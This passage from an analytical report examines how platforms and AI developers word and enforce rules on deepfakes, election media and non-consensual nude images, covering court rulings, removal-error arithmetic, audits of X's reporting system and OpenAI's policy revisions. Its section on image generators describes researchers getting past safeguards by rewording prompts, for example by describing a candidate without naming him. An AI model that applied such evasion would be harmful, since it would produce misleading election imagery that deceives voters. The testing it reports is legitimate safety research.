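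A dispute in Montana shows how a broad rule can catch satire. A political committee called Accountability in State Government sent out flyers with photographs of candidates, altered to include pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under the state's deepfake law, and the Commissioner of Political Practices began to investigate, according to *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a page on AI Challenge Watch, which tracks such lawsuits. The committee sued. In August 2026, on the eve of a hearing, the commissioner concluded that the flyers were satire and said all three complaints would be dismissed, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), published by the committee's lawyers at Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

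The commissioner took about four months to reach that view. The flyers were also difficult to judge, because a voter who glanced at one might have believed that the candidate had chosen the flag and the pronouns. A platform that banned all such alterations would face the same question thousands of times a day. Meta had a milder version of this problem in 2024, when it labeled photographers' real pictures "Made with AI".

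Free expression is a strong reason to limit removals, but firms can do that without a narrow definition. Twitter's 2020 rule covered any significant alteration but reserved removal for the worst cases. Free expression also doesn't justify Facebook's requirement that content be made with AI, since satirists can use AI too and people can deceive with ordinary editing software.

### What each kind of error costs

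The choice between a narrow and a broad rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose users post one million altered videos, of which 10,000 (1%) are harmful. Moderators following the narrow rule remove 20% of the harmful videos and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Those following the broad rule remove 80% of the harmful videos and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
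| Harmful videos removed | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmful videos missed | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless videos removed | 990 | 49,500 |
| Share of removed videos that were harmful | 67% | 14% |

The broad rule catches four times as many harmful videos, but about six in seven of its removals are mistakes. Harmless videos are so much more common that even a small error rate leads to many mistaken removals.

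Let M be the harm from missing a harmful video and R the harm from removing a harmless one. The total harm is 8,000M + 990R under the narrow rule and 2,000M + 49,500R under the broad rule. The broad rule is better when a missed video is more than about 8.1 times as bad as a wrongful removal (6,000M > 48,510R). For example, the narrow rule does less harm if a missed video is five times as bad (40,990R against 59,500R), while the broad rule does less if it is twenty times as bad (89,500R against 160,990R).

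The number of wrongful removals worth accepting to catch a fake depends on the harm the fake could do. Catching one that tells people the wrong voting day probably justifies many wrongful removals, while catching one that makes a senator look foolish probably does not. This favors separate definitions for separate harms, which is close to what the Oversight Board asked for when it told Meta to specify the harms it wanted to prevent.

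The result also depends on how common harmful videos are. If 10% of the altered videos were harmful and removal rates stayed the same, the broad rule would be better whenever missing a harmful video was more than about 0.7 times as harmful as a wrongful removal. If only 0.1% were harmful, a miss would have to be more than about 82 times as harmful. A broad rule is therefore better suited to categories where most content is harmful, such as fake nudes of real people, than to political video in general.

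A weaker remedy also changes the calculation. Suppose moderators label videos instead of removing them, a label prevents half the harm a video would do, and a mistaken label does a tenth as much harm as a mistaken removal. The broad rule is then better once a missed video does about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrongful removal. This is a good argument for Meta's 2024 decision to widen its definition and replace removal with labels, but it fails if most of the labels never appear.

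Firms and the public may also weigh the same errors differently. A platform hears from users whose posts it removes, but the person harmed by a video it fails to remove may not have an account. A company could therefore do this calculation honestly and still choose a rule that is too narrow for everyone else.

### What firms can detect

Firms may also limit a ban to content they can detect. Meta gave the Oversight Board a similar explanation, saying that in 2020 it had considered videos of speech the easiest kind to detect reliably. ElevenLabs' list of blocked voices is a clearer example.

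The closest evidence about developers is indirect. Klyman found that usage policies are hard to enforce and that developers rarely disclose how they enforce them. Klyman also warned that strict enforcement can obstruct researchers and limit beneficial uses. Developers therefore have some reason to prefer definitions that their filters can apply without many false alarms.

But firms often ban things they can barely detect, as developers of downloadable models do. Anthropic forbids users to hide who sponsors political content, even though a user's request seldom reveals the sponsor. Such a ban still gives the company grounds to act when a journalist or researcher finds a violation. Facebook's AI condition is another example, since nobody could consistently detect deepfakes in 2020.

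Detection is therefore a better explanation for filters and automatic labels than for the text of most policies.

### What American law requires

American law leaves platforms largely free to choose their definitions. Courts generally assume that the First Amendment restricts the government and does not bind private platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives platforms broad immunity from liability for what their users post. A platform therefore faces little legal risk for leaving up a deceptive video, and usually little for taking it down. This removes one of the pressures that might otherwise widen firms' definitions, though it does not itself push firms to narrow them.

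Publishing a promise also carries some risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public commitments. A platform that promised to remove every misleading video would break its promise daily. But a firm can reduce this risk without narrowing a definition, by promising less about enforcement, as Meta and X do when they write that they "may" act. No firm named in these cases has publicly cited this risk as its reason for a narrow definition.

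Several states have tried to impose their own definitions, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's attempts. The first, AB 2655, would have required platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates close to elections (Bloomberg Law, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode the whole statute (Daily Journal, *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law*, 2025). He then permanently blocked the law and entered final judgment for X and the video platform Rumble (MLex, *California election deepfake law permanently blocked by US judge*, 2025).

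The second law, AB 2839, applied to the people who shared the material. It covered media that someone had intentionally created or altered digitally, with or without AI, so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". This included invented acts as well as invented words. Facebook's critics had wanted much the same kind of definition in 2020. One of the plaintiffs was Christopher Kohls, who had made the Kamala Harris parody that Elon Musk reposted.

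Mendez paused most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", as the Associated Press (2024) reported. He struck it down on 29 August 2025. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and mentioned the robocalls in President Biden's voice. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means available, and he found several faults with this one:

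- It punished fakes that could harm a candidate and ignored equally false ones that could help.
- It required only that harm be reasonably likely, not that anyone had suffered it.
- It let anyone who received the content sue, even over a repost.
- It treated some speakers more leniently than others. Candidates could post fakes of themselves with a disclaimer, for example.

The court also found the law vague and partly under-inclusive. The law exempted satire and parody only if they carried a disclaimer, which forced speakers to say something they had not chosen to say. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) sums up the objection to such labels.

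Mendez suggested that California could write a narrower law, covering only false speech that actually interferes with voting or intimidates voters, or only demonstrably false statements about matters such as the date or place of voting. Neither version would cover the slowed Pelosi clip. He also suggested limiting lawsuits to candidates who had suffered harm.

The ruling made platforms' own tools part of the constitutional argument. California's expert said that political deepfakes spread too fast for the government to counter. The plaintiffs' expert answered that Community Notes and Grok were already flagging misinformation at scale, and Mendez found that California had no substantial evidence that such alternatives would fail. If judges continue to reason this way, weak platform rules will matter more because the law will do less to make up for them.

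Elsewhere the results have varied:

- **Hawaii.** In January 2026 a federal judge struck down a ban on "materially deceptive" election media, finding that it restricted political speech on the basis of content and speaker, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.
- **Montana.** On 16 September 2026 a federal judge barred the state from applying its deepfake law to the committee that sent the flyers. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reported that the ruling protected the committee's ads for that year's election. The order covers only the plaintiffs, so the state can still apply the law to others.
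- **Minnesota.** A 2023 law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election, knowing what it is and intending to harm a candidate or influence the result, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. A federal appeals court left it in force in February 2026 because a legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported. In a separate case, a judge dismissed X's claim under Section 230 for lack of standing and left its First Amendment claim pending, according to FindLaw.

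The court decided the Minnesota appeal on the issue of delay, so the ruling does not show that a broad political ban can survive a full constitutional challenge. Shapanka noted in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states.

These rulings came years after Facebook's 2020 rule, so they can't explain it, and the First Amendment would not have stopped Facebook from adopting a broader rule. But American free-speech law probably influenced the company through its staff. Lawyers trained in that tradition oversaw the early rules at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and some later described how strongly it had shaped their instincts.

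The law protects companies less when their own models make the images. Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools in May 2026, by 197 votes to 1, and xAI sued days before the ban took effect. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that a judge twice refused to block the ban and remarked that a company facing irreparable harm would have acted sooner. That ruling rested at least partly on xAI's delay. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought a law on intimate images would probably be much easier to defend than California's restrictions on political speech.

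xAI also faces a proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes that Grok made of them. A federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Lawsuits of this kind give developers a reason to write broad bans on sexualised images, and xAI's ban did become broader in 2026, though the company may have had other reasons.

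### Products, customers and political parties

Critics of Grok suspect that xAI kept its rules loose because sexual images were part of the product. In a court filing, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office pointed to Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes and argued that their risks were well known, citing more than half a billion dollars set aside for possible losses from these and other legal claims. This is an opponent's account, and a reserve for lawsuits does not show why xAI worded its policy as it did. xAI could also have banned every sexualised edit of a real person and still offered sexual images of invented adults, so the product did not require the gap in the policy.

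The best-documented commercial motive concerns a different prohibition, OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI removed it on 10 January 2024, in the same rewrite that changed its rules on campaigning. In an interview that Army Technology published, a spokesperson told Verdict that the company was already working with DARPA, the US military's research agency, on cybersecurity tools, and that it was unclear whether the old wording allowed such work. OpenAI kept its bans on developing weapons and harming people, so it replaced a broad category with specific harms, partly to make room for a government customer. OpenAI said its aim was clarity, while the managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out that the change came during the war in Gaza.

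OpenAI's change shows that a customer can affect how a developer words a ban, but it is not evidence about rules on deception. Anthropic kept its ban on disinformation campaigns when it described an exception for government intelligence work.

There is less evidence on the role of competitors. Klyman found that some developers use their policies to keep rivals or particular industries from using their models, which is a commercial motive for adding restrictions. Developers also copy one another. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence, including its restrictions, so one firm's wording can spread without anyone reconsidering it. Only nine of the 30 policies in Klyman's survey explicitly prohibited political content. A developer that banned campaigning therefore turned away customers whom most of its rivals did not expressly exclude, which may have made such bans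 harder to keep.

Platforms also face pressure from both parties. Donald Trump's personal lawyer, Rudy Giuliani, tweeted a link to the Pelosi video and later deleted the tweet, while Democrats demanded that Facebook take the video down. The Georgetown Law Technology Review predicted that any policy would dissatisfy at least one side. A technical test helps because the company can say that a video was not made with AI without saying whether it is fair to the politician.

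Precise rules have helped firms resist governments before. In 2012 the anti-Muslim video *Innocence of Muslims* led to violence in several countries. Facebook's rule allowed attacks on a religion but not on its followers, and its staff found no attack on Muslims as people, so they left the video up. The Obama administration asked YouTube to reconsider hosting the video. YouTube refused, although it had temporarily restricted access in Egypt and Libya.

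A firm can still be politically cautious without writing a narrow rule. Twitter's test for altered media was no more partisan than Facebook's, and it covered the Pelosi clip. Facebook faced political anger at the January 2020 hearing despite its narrower wording.

### Which motives are on the record

A company's public explanation for a narrow definition is evidence of the reason it wanted people to believe, and may be incomplete. The table separates what firms and their staff have said or done from what observers can only infer.

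| Motive | On the record | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Former Facebook staff described replacing value judgements with observable tests | The same aim produced the conditions in the 2020 rule |
| Free expression | Facebook in 2020 and OpenAI in 2025 both cited it | It was the main reason for the exact wording |
| Detection | Meta told the Oversight Board that fake speech on video had been the easiest to detect | Firms leave out harms because they cannot find them |
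| Legal risk | X and xAI sued to block state laws | Firms narrow definitions to avoid breaking promises |
| Government customers | OpenAI cited work with DARPA when it dropped the military ban | Such customers influence rules on deception |
| Product features | Grok has a "Spicy" mode | xAI kept its ban narrow to protect that mode |
| Party pressure | Facebook said it gave special weight to politicians' speech | Firms choose technical tests to avoid judging politicians |

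Facebook wanted a rule on deepfakes because it expected them to become a bigger problem, but that doesn't explain why the rule left out ordinary editing.

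## Is the wording at fault, or the enforcement?

The main objection to blaming narrow definitions is that companies had often already banned the harmful content but failed to stop it. Sora, for example, generated videos of Bryan Cranston despite OpenAI's opt-in rule for likenesses. If most failures are like this, rewriting definitions will do little.

### Three questions for any incident

Three questions, asked in order, sort most incidents:

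1. Was the content outside the text of the rules at the time? If so, the wording let it through.
2. If it was inside the text, did the company fail to notice it? Then the fault lies in detection.
3. If the company had notice of it, did it leave the content up anyway? Then the fault lies in review, staffing or will.

A company has notice once its own systems flag an item or somebody reports it, even if no employee reads the report. Otherwise it could avoid the third group by ignoring reports.

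| Case | Group | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed Pelosi clip, Facebook, 2019 | Outside the text | No |
| Looped Biden clip, Facebook, 2023 | Outside the text | No: the Oversight Board agreed with Meta |
| Martin Luther King videos, Sora, 2025 | Outside the rule on likeness | No: OpenAI said it allowed historical figures |
| Harris parody, X, 2024 | Outside, or inside and left up | Yes: it depends on how far the video confused viewers |
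| Bikini edits of adults, Grok, New Year 2026 | Outside, or inside and left up | Yes: "sexual" and "pornographic" did not settle it |
| Scottish councillor, Facebook, 2025 | Outside, or inside and left up | Yes: Meta and the Board's majority disagreed |
| Health campaigner, Meta's platforms | Outside, or inside and left up | Yes: Meta and the Board disagreed |
| Sexualised images of children, Grok, New Year 2026 | Inside, undetected before publication | Not on the text, but it is unclear when xAI knew |
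| Bryan Cranston, Sora, 2025 | Inside, undetected | No |
| Biden robocall, ElevenLabs, 2024 | Inside, undetected | Hardly |
| Mozilla's test ads, ChatGPT, 2024 | Inside, undetected | Partly: OpenAI might have reviewed the account later |
| AI nude of an Indian public figure, Instagram | Inside, reported and left up | No: Meta removed it once the Board took the case |
| Haifa video, Facebook, 2025 | Inside the rule on labels, reported and left unlabelled | Partly: Meta argued that a label would have come too late |

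A rule clearly covered six of these thirteen cases and clearly did not cover three, so narrow wording cannot be the whole explanation. The proportions mean little beyond that, because journalists and the Oversight Board chose most of the cases, and the Board tends to pick hard ones. The table also leaves out cases where enforcement worked, such as the Dean Phillips bot, which broke OpenAI's rules and lost its access within days.

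Two companies' results can look almost the same from outside but need opposite repairs, depending on which group is largest. Suppose a rule covers a share c of harmful posts, the company finds a share f of those, and it acts on a share a of what it finds, so that it deals with c × f × a of all harmful posts. If c is 0.9, f is 0.6 and a is 0.1, the company deals with 5.4% of them. A perfect definition would raise that to 6%, while acting on everything it found would raise it to 54%. A second company, with a c of 0.1 and the other two at 0.8, deals with 6.4%, and a perfect definition would raise that to 64%.

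### Fifty nude images on X

For fake nudes on X in 2024, the value of a was close to zero. Qiwei and colleagues generated five realistic pictures of nude women with AI, and checked with face recognition and reverse image searches that none resembled an actual person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, for 50 posts in total.

The researchers then posed as the women and reported each post separately through X's web forms. In half of the reports they claimed copyright in the picture, and in the other half they said that the picture showed the person reporting it and had been posted without her consent.

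| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Average views per post | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

X's written policy covered these images and promised to suspend the original posters, so the wording wasn't the problem. Low reach doesn't explain the result, since hardly anyone saw the posts in either group. X seemed to handle each woman's pictures as a batch, so the 50 reports were not independent decisions. But even if X made only one decision per woman in each group, or ten in all, the probability of such a clean split by chance would be 1 in 252.

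X's nudity form asked for official identification and its copyright form did not, which complicates the comparison because the women did not exist and so had no identification. X may have set the nudity reports aside for lack of proof, but it never replied to ask for any.

The law is the likelier explanation. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice or risk losing their protection against copyright suits. No federal law at the time required X to remove a non-consensual nude. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the audit's lead author as saying, "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies." The outcome therefore depended on which category the reporter chose, although the pictures and the harm were the same.

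Copyright is a poor substitute for a rule on consent. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by the same research group, points out that Congress designed the Act to protect copyright holders. A woman usually owns the copyright only if she took the picture herself, and she may own no rights to a synthetic image. To report an image, she must also give her name and street address, which X passes on to the person who posted it. In trial runs, reporting one copy did not remove duplicates, even those posted by the same account.

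The audit was small, covered one platform and predates X's new policy of August 2026. It also predates the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline for removals, which took effect on 19 May 2026 and extends to known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). A report of nudity now has legal force, as a copyright notice did in the audit, at least if the image meets the Act's definition.

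The evidence that platforms have built reporting forms is stronger than the evidence that they respond to reports. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms around the deadline and found a way to report such images on all but Apple's App Store, but it did not test removals. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) gave instructions for people whose reports had gone unanswered. Advocates quoted in Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) expected that someone would have to take companies to court.

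Strong enforcement also causes errors. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and immunity for mistaken removals encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries about false reports against sex workers and trans people, and about the effect on political speech.

### Image generators and their makers' rules

Researchers can run a similar test on developers' rules by asking a tool for something its maker forbids. Before the 2024 US election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024), which later counted Grok's images, wrote 40 prompts, half about Biden or Trump in compromising situations and half about voting. Its researchers tried each prompt on four generators, then reworded prompts to get round the safeguards, for example by describing a candidate instead of naming him. A run counted as a failure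 if either the original or the reworded prompt produced an image that at least two of three researchers found realistic and misleading.

The tools failed in 41% of 160 runs. The candidate figure for DreamStudio below follows from the other results.

| Tool | Did its rules ban politicians? | Failures, candidates | Failures, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | Yes | 0% | 55% |
| Microsoft's Image Creator | No | 0% | 75% |
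| DreamStudio | No | 30% | 40% |
| Midjourney | No | 65% | 65% |

The written rules were a poor predictor of what the tools blocked. Image Creator blocked images of every candidate, although its rules did not ban politicians. ChatGPT Plus drew ballots and ballot boxes, even though OpenAI's policy named ballot boxes. Famous people are probably easier to block because a filter can look for a name or a well-known face, and an image of a hooded man beside a ballot box has neither.

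CCDH blamed the companies for not enforcing their policies, but it also wrote that the misleading pictures of voting "did not appear to violate" those policies. Both statements can be true because the companies' rules differed. OpenAI's ban on images of ballot boxes applied whatever their purpose. Midjourney banned images made to influence an election, so whether a picture broke the rule depended on what the user planned to do with it.

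The failure rates also depend on how well the tools draw. DreamStudio rarely refused anything but scored better than Midjourney, partly because many of its pictures contained obvious errors. A generator whose pictures improve will therefore fail this kind of test more often, even if its safeguards stay the same. Midjourney later pledged to block images of Biden and Trump, but CCDH still obtained misleading pictures of them in half of its tests for *Fake Image Factories II* (2024).

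Later tests were not much more reassuring. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest and found that restrictions were inconsistent, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself* (2025). In 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested six popular models before the midterms, and Norden and Harris (2026) concluded in *The Second AI Election* that users could easily get round the election safeguards. Several chatbots produced realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026).

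*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that when the Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October, it found real improvement at only one company. The chatbots did better with text. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, though most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

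Candidates became easier to fake too, at least with OpenAI's tools. In late October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator produced pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. ChatGPT Plus had produced none in the CCDH test of 2024. The prompts differed, so the two figures don't measure a trend, but between the tests OpenAI had replaced its ban on public figures with an opt-out. Filtering is now much harder, because the filter has to judge whether a picture would deceive someone instead of only recognising a politician.

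That change made OpenAI's rule better for satirists and teachers but harder for its filters to apply. Some of what looks like weak enforcement therefore results from a more careful definition, which complicates the choice between blaming the wording and blaming the enforcement.

These tests measure what somebody could make with the tools, and are little evidence of what voters saw. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false midterm claims across 12 platforms by 26 October. The count does not establish how many of them involved AI.

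### When nobody can tell what the rule covers

Vague wording makes the first of the three questions unanswerable. The Harris parody and the bikini edits are disputed because whoever applies the terms "significant confusion" and "pornographic" has to decide what they cover. A moderator with a few seconds to decide has to guess, and so does a model trained on the same wording. Depending on how cautious they are, they will refuse a harmless swimming photograph or allow an edit that undresses the swimmer.

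Research on Grok shows how many cases can be hard to classify. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled two million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026, weeks after X announced that it had blocked revealing edits of real people. Among the roughly 50,000 in which Grok had made an image, an AI model flagged 2,643 as containing sexualised images of real people made on request. Human annotators rejected more than two in five of these flags, leaving about 1,500, or 3% of the image conversations. This suggests that a platform relying on software alone will make many mistakes.

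Users also tended to ask for small changes. About 60% of the abusive requests were to make a person's appearance more revealing, 20% were to change the pose or camera angle, and only 5% were to replace clothes with swimwear. The swimwear share may be low because X's filter targeted bikinis, but the study has no earlier figure for comparison. A rule against "undressing" people does not specify which of several small edits breaks it, so each edit may be allowed even when the combined result should not be.

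Laws can have the same weakness. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* argues that the Act's ambiguous requirements give companies wide latitude to decide what counts as compliance.

Some vagueness is useful because a broad clause lets a company act against a trick nobody foresaw. But vagueness also means outsiders can't tell whether a post stayed up because a moderator judged it acceptable or because nobody reviewed it.

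### What companies publish and what outsiders can check

AI developers mostly publish the cases they caught. In October 2026, according to Ahmed, OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to create seven fictitious journalists and place almost 100 invented stories with news outlets. The case is evidence that a ban on fake personas can lead to action, but legitimate outlets had published some of the stories before OpenAI stopped the operation. These reports don't show how many operations a company missed or how many innocent users it suspended. Anthropic's published test scores show how its models respond, but they don't provide those figures either.

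Enforcement against models that anyone can download is often possible only on the sites that host them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 models for making deepfakes of particular people, mostly on the site Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads. Of more than 2,000 examined closely, 96% targeted women. The hosts' terms ostensibly prohibited such content, and the study attributed its presence to both loopholes and weak enforcement. Pressure from suppliers can achieve more than a site's own terms. Gao and colleagues note that MrDeepFakes, then the largest site for AI-generated pornography, closed in May 2025 after losing a critical service provider.

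Outsiders can test a public product, but much of the evidence stays with the company:

- A failed report comes without a reason. X did not answer any of the 25 nudity reports in the audit.
- A missing post is ambiguous. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve images from 1,436 conversations, and either the users or X's moderators might have deleted them.
- Private chats are invisible to researchers, so nobody outside a company can count the forbidden images that its users make and never post.

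Even public material takes some effort to study. Fontana and colleagues ran ten accounts that visited Grok's page at random times, and Qiwei and colleagues had to post fake nudes to find out whether X would remove them.

Better figures are possible. Anyone can estimate c, the share of harm that a rule covers, by checking a set of examples against the rule. Companies could reveal a by publishing, for each rule, how many reports they received, how many a person reviewed, how many led to action and how long that took. The share of violations that a company finds, f, is the hardest to estimate because the company's records contain only what it has found. Outside researchers would need to check a random sample of posts against the rules and compare the results with the company's record of what it had flagged.

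## How are policies changed, and who notices?

A company can change its own AI usage policy whenever it likes. The new text usually replaces the old one at the same web address, so users who kept no copy have nothing to compare it with. They then can't check whether a harmful item fell outside the rules in force at the time.

Companies announce many of these revisions, though critics often describe the revisions as quiet. Some are silent revisions, in which a company changes a policy's meaning without notice or describes the change only as a clarification. Companies also make some changes outside the published text. The table sorts five documented cases by what the public could learn at the time.

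| How the change was made | Case | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Announced with reasons | Meta's switch from removing manipulated media to labelling it, April 2024 | The change and the argument for it, before the labels appeared |
| Announced as a clarification | OpenAI's rule on high-stakes uses, October 2026 | That the rule had new wording, but not what had changed |
| Edited without notice | OpenAI's ban on military uses, January 2024 | Only that OpenAI had rewritten the page |
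| Changed in the product but not in the text | X's limits on Grok's image editing, January 2026 | The new limits, while the written rules stayed largely as they were |
| Changed in internal rules | Meta's standards for its chatbots, August 2025 | Nothing, until Reuters reported it |

Most of the major revisions on record were public, so it would be misleading to say that companies generally change their policies quietly. Twitter consulted its users before it settled its 2020 rule, OpenAI published its reasons for allowing images of public figures, and Anthropic explained in 2025 why it was lifting its ban on political advocacy. But the record is skewed toward announced changes, which are easy to find. Unannounced ones are recorded only if somebody notices them, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

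### When a clarification changes the rule

OpenAI logged its latest policy changes on 21 October 2026, a month before they took effect, and linked to the previous version. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises the changes in four bullet points. Two begin with "Clarified", including one on "requirements for high-stakes uses". The tracking service ConductAtlas has a copy from July with the old wording of that rule.

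| | July 2026 | Since 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden without human review | "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas" | "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas" |
| What that covers | No definition | "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps" that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other important interests |
| Sensitive areas | A list of 13, including housing, insurance and law enforcement | The same areas plus intelligence, now introduced by "such as" |

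Suppose a charity uses an AI agent to fill in and submit housing applications for its clients. The agent doesn't decide who gets a home, so on a natural reading the old rule didn't cover it. But its submissions affect people's interests in housing, so it now needs human review. OpenAI could reply that it had always meant this, and the new text is a sensible response to models that increasingly act for people. But a charity that read only the summary would have little reason to check whether the change affected its software. Anthropic had also widened a ban in its June 2024 update, citing "greater clarity".

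### The deletion of "military and warfare"

The best-documented unannounced edit to a usage policy concerns warfare, not deception. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm, including" both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". It replaced this with an instruction not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", kept weapons as an example ("develop or use weapons"), and removed the words "military and warfare". The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* (2024) includes screenshots of both versions.

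OpenAI disclosed in its change log for that day that it had rewritten the page "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", and The Independent quotes a similar notice that used the phrase "more readable". Neither notice mentioned the military. Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* revealed the deletion. The Intercept, an American investigative news site, already knew about the ban, having reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce it.

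OpenAI gave two explanations for the change. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, first said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, especially now that ordinary users could build their own chatbots. Felix called "Don't harm others" broad but easily grasped, and declined to say whether it ruled out all military use. In a later email, apparently the statement that The Intercept added to its article on 16 January, Felix said OpenAI also wanted to pursue some national security work, citing its cybersecurity project with DARPA. The two explanations are compatible, but only the second explains why OpenAI removed these particular words.

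Experts The Intercept consulted thought the meaning had changed. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. She saw a move from safety towards legality, since much military work is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, thought a ban limited to weapons would still allow support for the command systems and other infrastructure around them.

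How much changed in practice is less clear. The old list seemed to forbid an army clerk from using ChatGPT to process purchase orders, although one could argue that paperwork carries no high risk of physical harm. The new text plainly allows this use. But The Intercept also found custom chatbots, which suggests that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

OpenAI later brought back a restriction in a different form. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* records that by November 2025 the company required its own review and approval for "national security or intelligence purposes". The policy now in force adds law enforcement to that clause and refers to separate principles on mass domestic surveillance and on human judgement over the use of force. OpenAI now decides case by case whether to approve uses it once appeared to ban outright, and it mentioned the approval requirements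 in its summary of the 2026 changes.

In January 2024, OpenAI explained a change of arbitrator in more detail than the end of its military ban. Its *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates*, a set of questions and answers about new terms taking effect on 31 January, named the old and new arbitration firms.

### Changes that leave the text alone

A company can change what users may do without rewriting its policy. In January 2026, X restricted Grok's image editing well before its new written rules appeared, though it announced the restriction. Companies make other product changes without announcing them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that uses more than 400 social issues to track which requests models refuse over time. In tests on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's moderation tool and DeepSeek, the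 system could detect policy changes that companies had not publicly announced.

Tracking a model's refusals is useful because it needs no access to a company's documents, but refusals are indirect evidence of policy. A model may refuse more questions after retraining even if nobody decided on a new rule.

A company can also define a rule's terms outside the policy itself, as OpenAI did when it defined "political campaigning" on its help site. None of the 14 entries in the policy's change log mentions that definition, so someone who compared only versions of the policy could miss it, even though it determines what the clause covers.

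Companies can also reinterpret a rule. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous" and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a critic of the companies, but the dispute shows that comparing policy texts can miss a reinterpretation, since the wording had not changed.

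### Meta's internal rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document had more than 200 pages, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to the Reuters report carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, explained in Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* that Meta's staff and the contractors who trained its models used the document to decide which answers were acceptable. It governed what the chatbots could produce, not what users could do, so it was not a usage policy. But it probably influenced the chatbots more than the public rules did, because the people training them worked from it.

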